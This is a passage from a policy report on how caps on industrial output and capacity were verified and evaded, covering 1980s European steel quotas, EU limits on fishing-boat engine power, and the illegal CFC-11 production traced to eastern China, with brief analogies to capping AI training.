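- daily output by machine, shift and product
- the book of stock movements

These records made it hard to hide steel by altering a single figure. A company that left a batch out of its cast book still had to explain the electricity and oxygen it had paid for, the men on shift and the steel in its yard. The levy probably also helped keep the baseline accurate, since a company that exaggerated its output in 1978 would have paid a larger levy.

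The Commission later monitored steel shipments as well. The Irish parliament's report *Irish Steel Limited* (1988) lists accompanying documents and production certificates for certain products traded within the Community.

### Fines and disputes

Article 58 let the Commission fine a company up to the full value of the steel it had made over quota. The Commission usually charged 75 ECU (European Currency Units, the forerunner of the euro) a tonne for ordinary steel and 150 for special steel, but it could charge more if a company exceeded its quota by over 10%.

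The European Commission fined the Italian company Lucchini 411,600 ECU, or 75 ECU a tonne, for producing 5,488 tonnes over its quota, and gave it two months to pay. Lucchini told the European Court of Justice that it had stored most of the excess. But the quotas covered production as well as deliveries, so inspectors did not have to wait for a sale to find a violation. At San Carlo, another Italian company, they first found an excess of 1,045 tonnes and eventually 2,007. That was more than 10% over quota, but the Commission charged only 82.5 ECU a tonne because the company was in financial difficulty, according to the court's papers.

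By February 1983 the Commission had fined 18 companies for overproduction, 11 of them Italian. The fines listed in Hansard (1983) total about 45.6 million ECU, of which Klöckner owed 33.4 million. At the standard rate, Klöckner's fines correspond to about 445,000 tonnes over quota. The list doesn't show how much of the money was collected.

Klöckner challenged its fines in the European Court of Justice. In *Klöcknerwerke v Commission* (1983), it argued that the Commission had underestimated the company's capacity and broken a promise not to fine it. It also pleaded an emergency. In a later case, which the court decided in December 1983, its only argument was necessity.

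The European Commission miscalculated the German steelmaker Thyssen's quota for the last quarter of 1980 and corrected the mistake only two weeks before the quarter ended. Early in 1981 Thyssen exceeded its next quota by 3,851 tonnes, which it supplied to a maker of electrical sheet, and the Commission fined it 288,825 ECU. The European Court of Justice's *Thyssen v Commission* (1983) records Thyssen's argument that it was only making up for the lost production and that officials had agreed to tolerate the excess. The Commission denied making any such promise and argued that its rules required a fine in any case.

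Thyssen also objected to the product categories. Steel for tubes and tinplate was exempt from the quotas, but the hot-rolled strip used for electrical sheet was not, although demand for it was strong. The Commission replied that exempting only the products that sold well would unfairly favor the companies that made them. It later accepted that strip for electrical sheet could have had the same exemption. As with China's induction furnaces, inspectors had to know what the steel was used for as well as how much was made.

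There is less evidence of companies hiding production altogether. Hansard's list includes one, Trasformazione Industriale Metalli of Italy, which was fined 3,000 ECU for failing to declare its output. That was the standard fine for exceeding a quota by 40 tonnes, so a company well over its quota could save money by declaring nothing, unless inspectors worked out the tonnage from its other records.

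Even a correct fine came late. Thyssen's excess dated from the first quarter of 1981, and the Commission fined it in June 1982.

### Subsidies in return for closures

To reduce capacity as well as output, the Commission used its control over subsidies. The treaty banned state aid to steelmakers, but all the governments were paying it. In 1980 the Commission began to authorise aid on certain conditions, and in August 1981 it made the conditions much stricter.

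Under the 1981 code, a company could receive aid only if it was carrying out a restructuring plan that cut its capacity, with an exception for short-term emergency aid. Governments had to submit their plans by September 1982 and make their last payments by the end of 1985. The Commission consulted the other member states on important cases, which gave rival steel countries a chance to object.

To qualify for aid, a steel company had to make a net cut in capacity. Belgium proposed aid for Laminoirs de Jemappes under a plan that would close an electric furnace but increase the company's rolling capacity by about 10,000 tonnes. In its *Commission Decision of 20 October 1982* (1982), the European Commission refused to count the furnace as a reduction. It measured closures in hot-rolled products, so closing a furnace could not offset an increase in rolling capacity.

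By the end of September 1982, governments had offered closures totalling only 14 million tonnes. Late that year their industry ministers met at Elsinore in Denmark and agreed on a target of 30 to 35 million tonnes by the end of 1985. In June 1983 the Commission issued a separate decision for each country, most of them authorising aid in return for a minimum cut. GATT's *Subsidies* (1984), a notice the Community filed under the world trade agreement of the time, puts the required total at 26.7 million tonnes. It adds that the Commission would monitor the payments and could suspend them if a country broke the conditions. An Italian diplomat called the demands on Italy "explosive", according to the press report *E.E.C. steel cuts ordered*.

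The Commission also made its approval of aid depend on compliance with the quotas and price rules, which gave it far more leverage than fines did. Governments paid their steelmakers about 37.8 billion ECU under the aid codes, more than 800 times the total fines on the 1983 list.

### How much capacity closed

By the end of 1986 the industry had closed 31.1 million tonnes, or 18%, of its hot-rolling capacity. The capacities and required cuts below come from the GATT notice, and the other figures come from Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán.

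| Country | Capacity in 1980 (million tonnes) | Cut required in June 1983 | Cut made by end of 1986 | Aid per tonne closed (ECU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 53.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 571 |
| Italy | 36.3 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1,872 |
| France | 26.9 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 1,488 |
| United Kingdom | 22.8 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1,038 |
| Belgium | 16.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1,239 |
| Netherlands | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 263 |
| Luxembourg | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 604 |
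| Denmark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,227 |
| Total | 168.6 | 26.7 | 31.1 | 1,215 |

The national cuts add up to about half a million tonnes more than the published total. The baseline figures also vary. A later Commission table, reprinted in Hansard (1987), puts West Germany's 1980 capacity at 51.9 million tonnes instead of 53.1 million. The difference equals almost a fifth of the German cut.

Italy made the largest cut, but from a baseline it had just raised. Its crude steel capacity grew by 10.4% between 1978 and 1980 (Hansard, 1982). From 1977 to 1984, it rose by 8.5%, while capacity in Britain, West Germany, Belgium and France fell by 18 to 19% (Hansard, 1985).

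These totals do not separate working mills from idle ones. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán describe the closed plants as obsolete or too small to be efficient. They report that the industry used 55% of its capacity in 1980, and hot-rolling mills used 69% of theirs after the closures. If the 55% also applied to hot rolling, about 76 million tonnes of hot-rolling capacity was idle in 1980, more than twice what later closed. Hot-rolling output would have been about 93 million tonnes before the closures and 95 million after them. So, as in China, the industry could close a lot of capacity without making less steel.

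In March 1985, about 2 million tonnes of Italy's reported cuts were still private plant that had been shut but not yet scrapped. According to Hansard (1985), the Commission was to supervise the scrapping. That July, the European Commission's *Rules on aid and financial transfers to the steel industry after 1985* (1985) proposed to allow future closure aid only for plants in production on 1 January 1986, so governments would no longer be able to pay owners to scrap mills that had already stopped. A company that later expanded without permission would have to repay its compensation.

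### Did the quotas speed up closures or protect weak companies?

The quotas were meant to support prices by limiting supply, which helped every steelmaker, including those that might otherwise have failed. They tied each company's output to its production in the late 1970s, so an efficient mill could not freely take customers from a less efficient one. Krupp complained that the rules even rewarded companies for delaying closures, because a company needed a large enough increase in capacity to earn a larger quota for a new plant, and closing an old plant offset part of that increase. Reischl answered that the Commission could make closures a condition of approving the new plant.

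The subsidies kept weak companies going more directly. More than 60% of the money went on continued operation and only 6% on closure costs. Four state-owned groups that had made 40% of the Community's steel received 78% of the aid. Italy's Finsider received the most and still needed two more bailouts. The Netherlands received the least aid per tonne but closed far more capacity than the Commission had required, which suggests that some plants would have closed without generous subsidies. The German government and the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens went to court to challenge some of the aid to their rivals, and lost.

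Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán reply that without a common policy, governments would probably have kept subsidising their own steelmakers against one another, as they had in the late 1970s, rather than leaving them to a free market. The Commission also gave governments somebody to blame for unpopular closures. The industry shed 273,000 jobs, 40% of the total, between the end of 1979 and the end of 1986.

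This is a good argument for the aid code, but a weaker one for the quotas. In February 1981 the Commission reported that its measures had so far slowed the growth of capacity but had not forced reductions. Most of the closures came after governments had agreed on a target and the Commission had made their aid conditional on minimum cuts. The quotas may have helped by keeping prices high enough for companies to survive an orderly closure programme, but that effect is hard to separate from that of the subsidies paid at the same time.

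### Why the quotas ended in 1988

Governments had agreed to return to free competition in stages. They lifted the quotas on coated sheet and reinforcing bar in January 1986, and on galvanised sheet a year later. After the closures, the Commission estimated that the industry still had 21.7 million tonnes of surplus hot-rolling capacity. In 1987 it offered to keep the remaining quotas until 1990 if steelmakers would close another 20 million tonnes. Eurofer and the Commission could not agree, and the quotas ended in July 1988.

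The treaty made the quota system easy to end, because only a unanimous Council could reject a Commission proposal to end it. The steel market had also recovered. By 1988 all the large steel groups except Finsider were reporting profits, so they had less reason to give up mills in return for protection.

Inspectors could detect overproduction when they had access to several independent records, but fines did not stop Klöckner from exceeding its quotas. Capacity fell mainly when the Commission could withhold money that governments and companies badly wanted.

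## The European Union's limits on fishing-boat size and engine power

Europe's steel quotas ended after nearly eight years, but its limits on the fishing fleet have been in force since 1983. The European Union uses each boat's size and engine power as proxies for how much fish the boat can catch. Neither proxy has worked well. Many owners run their engines above the power stated on their papers, and boats of unchanged size and power catch more every year as their equipment improves.

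The EU also caps output by setting yearly catch quotas for most major fish stocks. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, explained why these quotas were not enough in *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011). When a fleet can catch far more than its quotas allow, owners have expensive boats they can't fully use. Some may fish illegally, and ministers come under pressure to raise the quotas. In 2010 the ministers' limits for the north-east Atlantic were 34% above the level needed to sustain catches, down from 59% in 2005.

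### How the limits work

EU law defines a boat's fishing capacity by its gross tonnage (GT) and engine power, partly because officials can easily record both numbers and add up each one across a fleet. Gross tonnage measures the volume a boat encloses, not its weight. A boat with more volume can carry more fish and gear. Engine power, in kilowatts (kW), is the most the engine can deliver for propulsion, and it affects how big a net the boat can tow and how fast.

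Until 2002, EU ministers set each country targets for cutting its fleet, but the Commission concluded that these had failed to stop real catching power from growing. The EU replaced them with a ceiling on each country's tonnage and engine power and an "entry–exit" rule. Under that rule, an owner can add a boat of 100 GT and 300 kW, for example, only if boats with at least that much tonnage and power leave the fleet. Because the exchange is one for one, unlike most of China's current steel swaps, the rule can stop a fleet from growing but can't shrink it.

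To shrink their fishing fleets, governments pay owners to scrap their boats, partly with EU money. Suppose a country's fleet is at its ceiling of 10,000 gross tonnage (GT) and one owner scraps a 100 GT boat. If the owner got no subsidy, somebody else can add 100 GT. If the government paid, the ceiling drops to 9,900 GT, so nobody can replace the boat.

The fleet register therefore has to show whether the government paid for a boat's removal. When the auditors checked in 2010, Britain had scrapped 65 boats with money from the then-current EU fund, but officials had recorded 62 of them as leaving without aid and still listed the other three as active. France had failed to record the aid in 87 of its 155 entries.

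### Paying for boats that did not fish

The EU set aside €1.2 billion for 2007 to 2013 to adapt its fleets, including through scrapping schemes. From the start of 2007 to the end of 2009, the fleet shrank by 138,427 GT, almost all of the reduction the Commission wanted by 2010. But the European Court of Auditors examined subsidised projects in seven countries and found that some of the money had gone to boats that were already out of use.

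France paid nearly €1.3 million for a boat whose navigation licence had expired two years before it accepted the owner's application. Spain paid €1.6 million for a boat that had been idle since a severe fire nine months before its owner applied. The owner still met the scheme's requirement of 120 days of fishing in the previous year. In England, an owner had already moved a boat's licence to another of his boats. On officials' advice, he licensed the first boat again for nine days, then gave up the licence and collected £14,000.

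Other scrapped boats had been working but caught little of the species that the scrapping was meant to protect. France ran a scheme to reduce cod fishing in the Celtic Sea, and cod made up at most 0.4% of the landings of three boats it paid to scrap.

The national ceilings had also come to restrict the fleet barely at all. Fuel prices, mergers and falling fish stocks had helped to shrink it for years, and at the end of 2009 its tonnage was 90% of the entry–exit ceiling. Governments could have added almost 200,000 GT of boats without breaking the rules.

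Denmark cut its fishing fleet's tonnage by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without paying for scrapping. It let owners transfer their catch quotas, so one owner could take over another's quota and fish it with fewer boats. The auditors took this as evidence that transferable rights can encourage owners to retire boats, though they noted that Danish fisheries differ from the mixed fisheries elsewhere in the EU.

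### Technological creep

A boat with the same hull and engine can catch more than it did ten years ago if its owner fits a better fish-finder, satellite navigation or a new kind of net. Fisheries researchers call this technological creep. It is legal and does not change the boat's tonnage or its engine power in kilowatts. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, based on interviews about French, Danish and Basque fleets, describes the gradual spread of twin trawls. It also suggests that details officials do not usually record, such as net length or the number of winches, may substantially affect catches.

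EU money has paid for some of these improvements. The rules allowed subsidies for making boats safer or more efficient, but not for anything that increased their ability to catch fish. Governments checked that tonnage and kilowatts had not gone up, but did not adequately check whether the boats could catch more. One British skipper replaced an ordinary propeller with a subsidised nozzle system, then told auditors that the boat was faster and caught more.

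Estimates of the yearly rise vary. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies and found an average of 2%, according to ENN's *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity and deplete fish stocks*. The Commission put it at around 3% in 2008, and *Technological development in fisheries management* gives an average of 3.2%. Pauly warned in the announcement by UBC, the Canadian university where he and Palomares work, that people who miss this rise will also miss the danger of depleting a stock.

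The rise compounds, so a boat's catching power after *n* years at a yearly rate *r* is (1 + *r*)^*n* times its starting level. The table applies this to 100 boats whose tonnage and engine power never change.

| Yearly rise | Catching power after 10 years | Catching power after 20 years | Cut in the fleet needed to cancel 20 years of creep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 of the original boats | 149 | 33% |
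| 3% | 134 | 181 | 45% |
| 3.2% | 137 | 188 | 47% |

At 3%, a government that removes a quarter of its fleet over ten years has roughly kept catching power where it was.

The auditors applied the 3% rate to the fleets of the twelve countries that made up the EU in 1992. By 2008 those fleets had 29% less tonnage and engine power, but the auditors estimated that technology had made the remaining boats 60% better at catching fish. By that estimate, the fleets' total catching power had risen about 14% since 1992 (0.71 × 1.6 = 1.136).

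That result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At 2% a year, the remaining boats would have improved by only 37%, and total catching power would have fallen by about 3%. The official figure of 29% therefore greatly overstated the cut at any of the published rates, but it is less certain that catching power rose. A fixed ceiling gets looser every year as boats improve, and a fixed cap on AI training would loosen in the same way.

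### Engines that can exceed their certified power

Engine power is harder to verify than it seems. Manufacturers often sell one type of engine at several power ratings, and an installer can "derate" an engine, or lower its maximum power, by limiting its fuel or speed. An owner whose licence allows 200 kW can buy an engine capable of 368 kW, have it derated, and obtain a certificate for 200 kW. If somebody later reverses the adjustment, the boat's engine power rises by 84%, but its certificate still lists 200 kW.

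The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) advises governments to refuse a larger engine if the same manufacturer sells a smaller one that would be powerful enough.

Since May 2011 governments have had to certify new, replaced and modified engines above 120 kW on most types of fishing boat. They may issue a certificate only if the engine cannot exceed the stated power. They can delegate certification to classification societies, organisations that survey ships, but they remain responsible for it.

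Inspectors who looked only at paperwork had little chance of finding a reversed adjustment. A type-approval certificate covers an engine design, not the engine in a particular boat. For an emissions certificate, the manufacturer may test a single "parent" engine to represent a whole engine family. The fleet register contains the declared power, so it will match the certificate even if the certificate is false.

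Certifiers can seal the parts that control an engine's power, but they have to know the engine well. Sealing an adjustment bolt may not be enough, because somebody can grind down its end instead of turning it. On newer engines the limit may be a software setting, and inspectors often lack the manufacturer's tools to read it.

Reporters supported by Journalismfund Europe found problems throughout this process, including documents manipulated by distributors or manufacturers and seals tampered with after certification. Manufacturers told the reporters that owners were responsible for what they did with their engines at sea. Certifiers said they followed national law.

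### Measuring power at the propeller shaft

The Commission hired a consultancy, Roos Diesel Analysis, to find out how well governments were checking engines. Siggins (2019), in *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*, describes how the consultants tested 68 boats in 14 countries. They temporarily fixed strain gauges to each propeller shaft to measure its torque, or twisting force, and used another instrument to measure how fast it turned. They then ran the engine at full speed while the boat was travelling, fishing or pulling against a fixed point. The two measurements give the power:

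power in watts = 2π × torque in newton-metres × turns per second

A shaft that turns five times a second with a torque of 10,000 newton-metres delivers about 314 kW. If the gearbox wastes 3% of the engine's power, the engine produces about 324 kW. If that engine is certified for 221 kW, it is exceeding its certified power by about 47%.

Measured power exceeded certified power in 51% of the inspections, or about 35 boats. The consultants found indirect signs of cheating on about 16% of the boats and no signs on about 35%. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

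These figures don't show how common cheating is across Europe. The sample was small, and the consultants also followed up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish boat, which may have raised the share of offenders. But some owners may have escaped detection because they knew the inspectors were coming. The visits were supposed to be unannounced, but the consultants suspected that Irish authorities had told owners earlier than agreed. They found that somebody had tampered with the engine settings on one Irish boat before the test. The master then refused to go above 72% of the propeller's pitch, the blade angle that helps determine how hard the engine works. A French boat evaded its test, and the consultants could not test any boats in Greece despite several attempts.

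Governments had done little testing of their own. The European Commission (2013) had reported that by November 2012 only eleven of 22 countries had a plan for selecting engines to verify. The 2019 study found such plans in eleven of the 15 countries it examined, but five countries had carried out checks only once between 2012 and 2014. Authorities in Germany, Ireland and Scotland doubted whether their fisheries inspectors had the legal power to physically test engines. The consultants judged the national systems ineffective, according to Agence Europe's *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*.

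### Continuous monitoring from 2028

In May 2018 the Commission had already proposed permanent power meters for some boats, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the fisheries control system*. The proposal was part of a revision of the Control Regulation, the main EU law on fisheries enforcement. The EU adopted it in 2023, but the rules on engine power do not apply until 10 January 2028. The meters will measure torque and speed at the shaft, much as the consultants did, and store the results on board.

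The European Commission's *Technical specifications and guidance for the implementation of devices* (2025) sets out which boats the law covers:

- Boats certified above 221 kW that tow their gear, such as trawlers, need a meter if national governments and the EU's fisheries control agency jointly judge them to be at high risk of breaking the power rules.
- Boats certified at 120 to 221 kW need one if they use bottom trawls or Danish seines, another kind of towed net, in the Plaice Box, a protected area of the North Sea.
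- If a check of any other boat's data suggests that it has too much power, the government must either test the engine or make the owner fit a meter.
- Governments may also require meters on risky boats that tow gear and have a certified power of 221 kW or less.

The law met resistance during negotiations. An *Explanatory Note* on the Parliament's proposed changes warned that three amendments would make engine power harder to control and could lead to excess fishing capacity and overfishing.

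Some existing boats have shafts that cannot take a meter, and the European Commission has not found another method it considers good enough for certification. It suggests that governments could reasonably require structural changes to these boats. It also expects tampering to become a bigger concern as more boats carry meters. Even a perfect meter would check only whether a boat was keeping to its certified power, so it would not prevent technological creep.

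### The fleet and its enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the environmental group Oceana published an analysis of 50 trawlers and purse seiners (boats that encircle shoals with a net) in the Spanish Mediterranean. Oceana (2025) alleges that 94% of them had more engine power than their certificates showed, and that 20% were above the legal maximum for their type. Oceanographic Magazine's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts* reports that the boats were certified for a total of 14,393 horsepower but actually had 32,980. If those numbers are right, the certificates left out more than half of the boats' power.

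Fifty Spanish boats cannot represent the whole EU fleet, and Oceana campaigns for tighter controls. But some fishermen openly describe using engines more powerful than their licences allow. One skipper told the Green European Journal that his family's previous boat had more than 1,000 horsepower on a licence for 500. The reporters supported by Journalismfund Europe conclude that most of the EU's bottom trawlers have much more power than the rules allow. Their evidence includes interviews with fishermen, officials and certifiers, but no government publishes a count of these offences that could confirm their conclusion.

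The boats in Oceana's sample also show a weakness in the 2028 rules. Their certified power averages 288 horsepower (about 212 kW), just below the 221 kW at which boats that tow gear face the joint risk assessment. Their actual power averages about 485 kW. An owner could therefore avoid the assessment by understating the engine's power, the offence the meters are meant to detect. Spain could close this gap by requiring meters on boats with less certified power, or by using speed and catch records to choose boats for testing.

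In 2022, Spain raised the legal maximum engine power for its Mediterranean trawlers to 665 kW rather than reduce their power. Fishermen in the Catalan port of Palamós have agreed on a management plan that includes cutting engines to 500 horsepower or less, but such local limits are rare.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in July, counts 68,085 valid fishing licences in 2024, 6% fewer than in 2020. After the 2019 study, the Commission opened 15 pre-infringement dialogues, which precede formal legal action, and it reports that many governments have since done more to certify and verify engines. It also opened ten formal procedures on fisheries control between 2020 and 2024, but none concerned engine power. Since January 2026, governments have had to apply more uniform minimum penalties for fisheries offences,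 but inspectors will still have to rely mainly on data checks and occasional physical tests until the meters arrive.

Inspectors need to measure engines without warning, because a certificate cannot show how an owner has adjusted an engine after it was issued. Governments also have to lower a cap on a proxy measure as techniques improve, or the cap will become less restrictive each year.

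## The closure of CFC production and the illegal CFC-11 found in 2018

Manufacturers once used CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to end CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, and by 2006 they reported almost none. In 2018, scientists who measure the air concluded that somebody was probably still making one of these gases, CFC-11.

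CFC-11 escapes into the air when companies make foam with it and stays there for decades, so instruments thousands of kilometres away will detect it even if the companies leave it out of their records. By contrast, an inspector has to board a trawler to learn its true engine power.

### Limits on production and trade

The *Montreal Protocol* set falling limits on how much CFC each country could produce and use. These were output caps, in tonnes of gas. Industrial countries measured their cuts against 1986 levels and had to stop production by 1996, apart from a few exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries measured theirs against their average for 1995 to 1997. They had to freeze production in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

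The later baseline was generous to China, whose use of ozone-depleting substances grew by over 12% a year from 1986 to 1997. At that rate, a baseline centred on 1996 is about three times as high as one from 1986.

A second limit applied to each country's consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Without this limit, a country could have closed its own factories and bought the same gas abroad. Governments report their production, imports and exports every year to the treaty's secretariat, which can compare one country's exports with another's imports. The limits do not count feedstock, which is gas that a factory uses up in making another chemical.

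The treaty also gave countries an economic reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a manufacturer could not move to a non-member country and sell CFCs back to members. Members that broke their limits risked trade sanctions, according to a report on China's order to end CFC production (Oneindia, 2007). Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

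### Paying China to close its plants

By 1997 China was the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting substances, making about 95,800 tonnes a year. The Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance under the Protocol, paid for much of the phase-out, and the World Bank ran the main programme.

The Bank had first paid individual companies to stop. According to the World Bank (2014), this was slow and expensive and gave no control over the national total. From 1997 it funded plans for whole industries instead. Companies bid each year for closure contracts, stating how much they would phase out and what it would cost, and the bids with the lowest cost per kilogram won. The Bank released money as the companies made the promised cuts. The programme cost $440 million across all the industries it covered. China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early.

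A plan for China's tobacco industry, which used CFC-11 to puff up shredded leaf, shows how the payments worked. The Fund offered $11 million, or about $10 a kilogram, to end the use of 1,090 tonnes. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the Fund spread the money over several years and made each payment conditional on meeting the previous year's target. UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out In China* includes a schedule for dismantling 73 production lines in 58 factories. An inspector can use such a list to check whether each machine has been removed from its address.

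The Multilateral Fund (2014) says its funding system includes independent verification of results and penalties for missing them. The World Bank says the dismantling of old equipment "was verified and certified", but does not explain who checked it or how.

Scrapping idle plants, as China's provinces did with steel, could not bring China under a limit on output. But idle plants can restart, and the Fund later paid to remove them too. In 2013 it offered China up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, less harmful gases that had replaced CFCs in many uses. The payment covered unused capacity, and China agreed to dismantle the lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. The UN's environment programme, UNEP (2013), reported that China also promised that plants receiving the money would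 not switch to making HCFCs as feedstock. Without that promise, an owner could have taken the payment and kept the plant running to make feedstock, which was exempt.

All of this dealt only with plants that China had declared.

### How scientists noticed the missing decline

With production over, CFC-11 should have been leaking only from old foam and refrigeration equipment, in smaller amounts each year. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys the gas slowly, and on average it lasts for more than 50 years. Scientists can therefore estimate emissions from the amount left in the air:

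emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

Suppose the air holds 5.75 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses 100,000 tonnes a year to sunlight. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If the fall then slows to 37,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to 63,000.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used measurements from remote sites run by NOAA, the American atmospheric agency. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. The paper calculated that annual emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes to 67,000, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

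Changes in the winds could have produced some of this by altering how fast the gas reached the upper atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues ran detailed simulations with the weather of those years and found that the increase might be overstated by as much as half. But winds alone could not explain it, because the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced that growth.

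Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the gas came from eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn samples high in CFC-11 also tended to be high in other industrial gases, and the winds that carried this air had passed over that region.

Old foam was an unlikely source. Montzka and colleagues calculated that, for foam to explain the emissions, the share of stored gas escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. Feng reports in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* that the Protocol's technical panel compared the extra 13,000 tonnes to the disposal of 13 million large refrigerators every year. New, unreported production was therefore the best explanation, though nobody had yet found a factory responsible for it.

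### Tracing the gas to eastern China

In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search using two stations much nearer the suspected source. Gosan in South Korea is about 1,000 kilometres from it, and Hateruma in Japan about 2,000. When the wind blows from a place that emits CFC-11, a station records a spike above the clean background. Rigby's team used weather data to simulate how gas from each area would travel, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the spikes. They explained their work in The Conversation (2019), a website where academics write for the public.

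Researchers estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes either way. They wrote in Dialogue Earth that the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions.

The rest could have come from almost any region without a monitoring station nearby. A later NOAA study attributed 86% of the global rise to Asia as a whole, and UNEP reports that western and tropical Asia probably contributed significantly, along with eastern China.

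Even in eastern China, the measurements could not identify a company. They showed roughly where CFC-11 was entering the air. The gas may escape from a foam factory hundreds of kilometres from the plant that made it.

Emissions were a poor guide to how much CFC-11 was being made, because foam traps most of the CFC-11 used to blow it and releases it over decades. The Montreal Protocol's technical experts estimated that undeclared plants produced 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, several times the measured rise in emissions. UNEP's *CFC-11* puts total undeclared production from 2007 to 2019 at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. World production had peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

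By this estimate, illegal production began around 2007, the year China closed its last declared plants, and went undetected for about 11 years. An earlier hint was that CFC-11 levels did not fall faster after 2002, although scientists had expected them to as production ended and old foam had less gas left to release.

### What foam makers told investigators

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, talked directly to Chinese foam companies. *Blowing It* (EIA, 2018), published less than two months after the paper by Montzka and colleagues, presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. These were more than 85% of the companies EIA surveyed. Laboratories later found the gas in foam samples supplied by some of them.

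Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly because it was cheaper. The legal alternative, HCFC-141b, cost about $150 a tonne more, a company representative told EIA, according to Global Insulation (2018). HCFC-141b also damages ozone, and the Protocol was phasing it out in turn, which made illegal use of CFC-11 more profitable. Some manufacturers said that shrinking supplies and rising prices of HCFC-141b had pushed them back to CFC-11, Feng writes. Meanwhile, stricter energy rules for buildings were increasing demand for insulation.

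The interviews also showed how companies avoided inspectors. Some kept legal chemicals "just for show", and producers of CFC-11 moved from site to site, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). Suppliers could blend CFC-11 into polyols, the liquid ingredients of foam, and EIA warned that it could be exported in these mixtures.

Eighteen companies are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of an industry with thousands, and EIA's suggestion that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms had switched is speculative. Feng reports EIA's estimate of Chinese production as 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year, well below what the Protocol's experts later thought necessary. But the interviews provided named users, a motive and a description of the trade, which the air samples could not. The foam tests make it hard to dismiss the interviews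 as sales talk.

### Raids and fines

Chinese authorities uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes, according to China Daily. The lowest estimate of worldwide illegal production over the same period is about 250,000 tonnes, about 3,000 times the amount seized.

The hunt became more serious after the 2018 reports. In UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the Chinese government described three hidden factories that officials had dismantled:

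| Place and date | Where it was hidden | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, July 2018 | Behind a seafood workshop | Two sets of equipment, 145 tonnes of raw material, no production records |
| Mengzhou, Henan, July 2018 | Idle plant of a machinery company | One set of equipment, 32.6 tonnes of raw material, 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 |
| Bo'ai, Henan, May 2019 | Idle workshop of a resin company | Two sets of equipment, 70 tonnes of raw material, 13 tonnes of CFC-11 |

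By October 2019 the police had arrested two main suspects in the Bo'ai case and were looking for two others. The Dandong case was in court, and five suspects in the Mengzhou case were on bail.

Foam makers risked little by using CFC-11. From August to October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies, tested products from 394 of them and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. The average fine was about $34,000, which a company would save by using 230 tonnes of CFC-11 at the price difference reported to EIA. If even one in ten of the inspected companies was using CFC-11, each of those had only about a 5% chance of being fined. The expected fine was then about $1,700, which a company would save by using 12 tonnes.

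Fewer than 1% of the companies inspected were fined, but more than 85% of those in EIA's survey admitted using CFC-11. EIA may have approached companies that were more likely to be breaking the rules, and the inspections followed weeks of publicity, so offenders may have already switched back to legal alternatives. In 2021 EIA still thought that China's enforcement figures did not explain the scale of the emissions.

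The government also gave provincial officials portable detectors so they could test foam samples on the spot before sending them to a laboratory. Ten makers of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity. The top reward was about twice the average fine.

### Controlling carbon tetrachloride

CFC-11 is made mainly from carbon tetrachloride, a liquid that chemical plants produce as a by-product of making other chlorine compounds. In 2018, Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, urged the Chinese government to focus on controlling carbon tetrachloride. China had thousands of foam makers and an unknown number of hidden CFC plants, but only 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride in this way. The supply of advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies.

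Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, because a carbon tetrachloride molecule is heavier than a CFC-11 molecule. Making 40,000 tonnes a year would therefore have taken at least 45,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Small thefts might go unnoticed, but losses on that scale should show up if someone compares how much carbon tetrachloride the plants make with how much they store, convert and sell.

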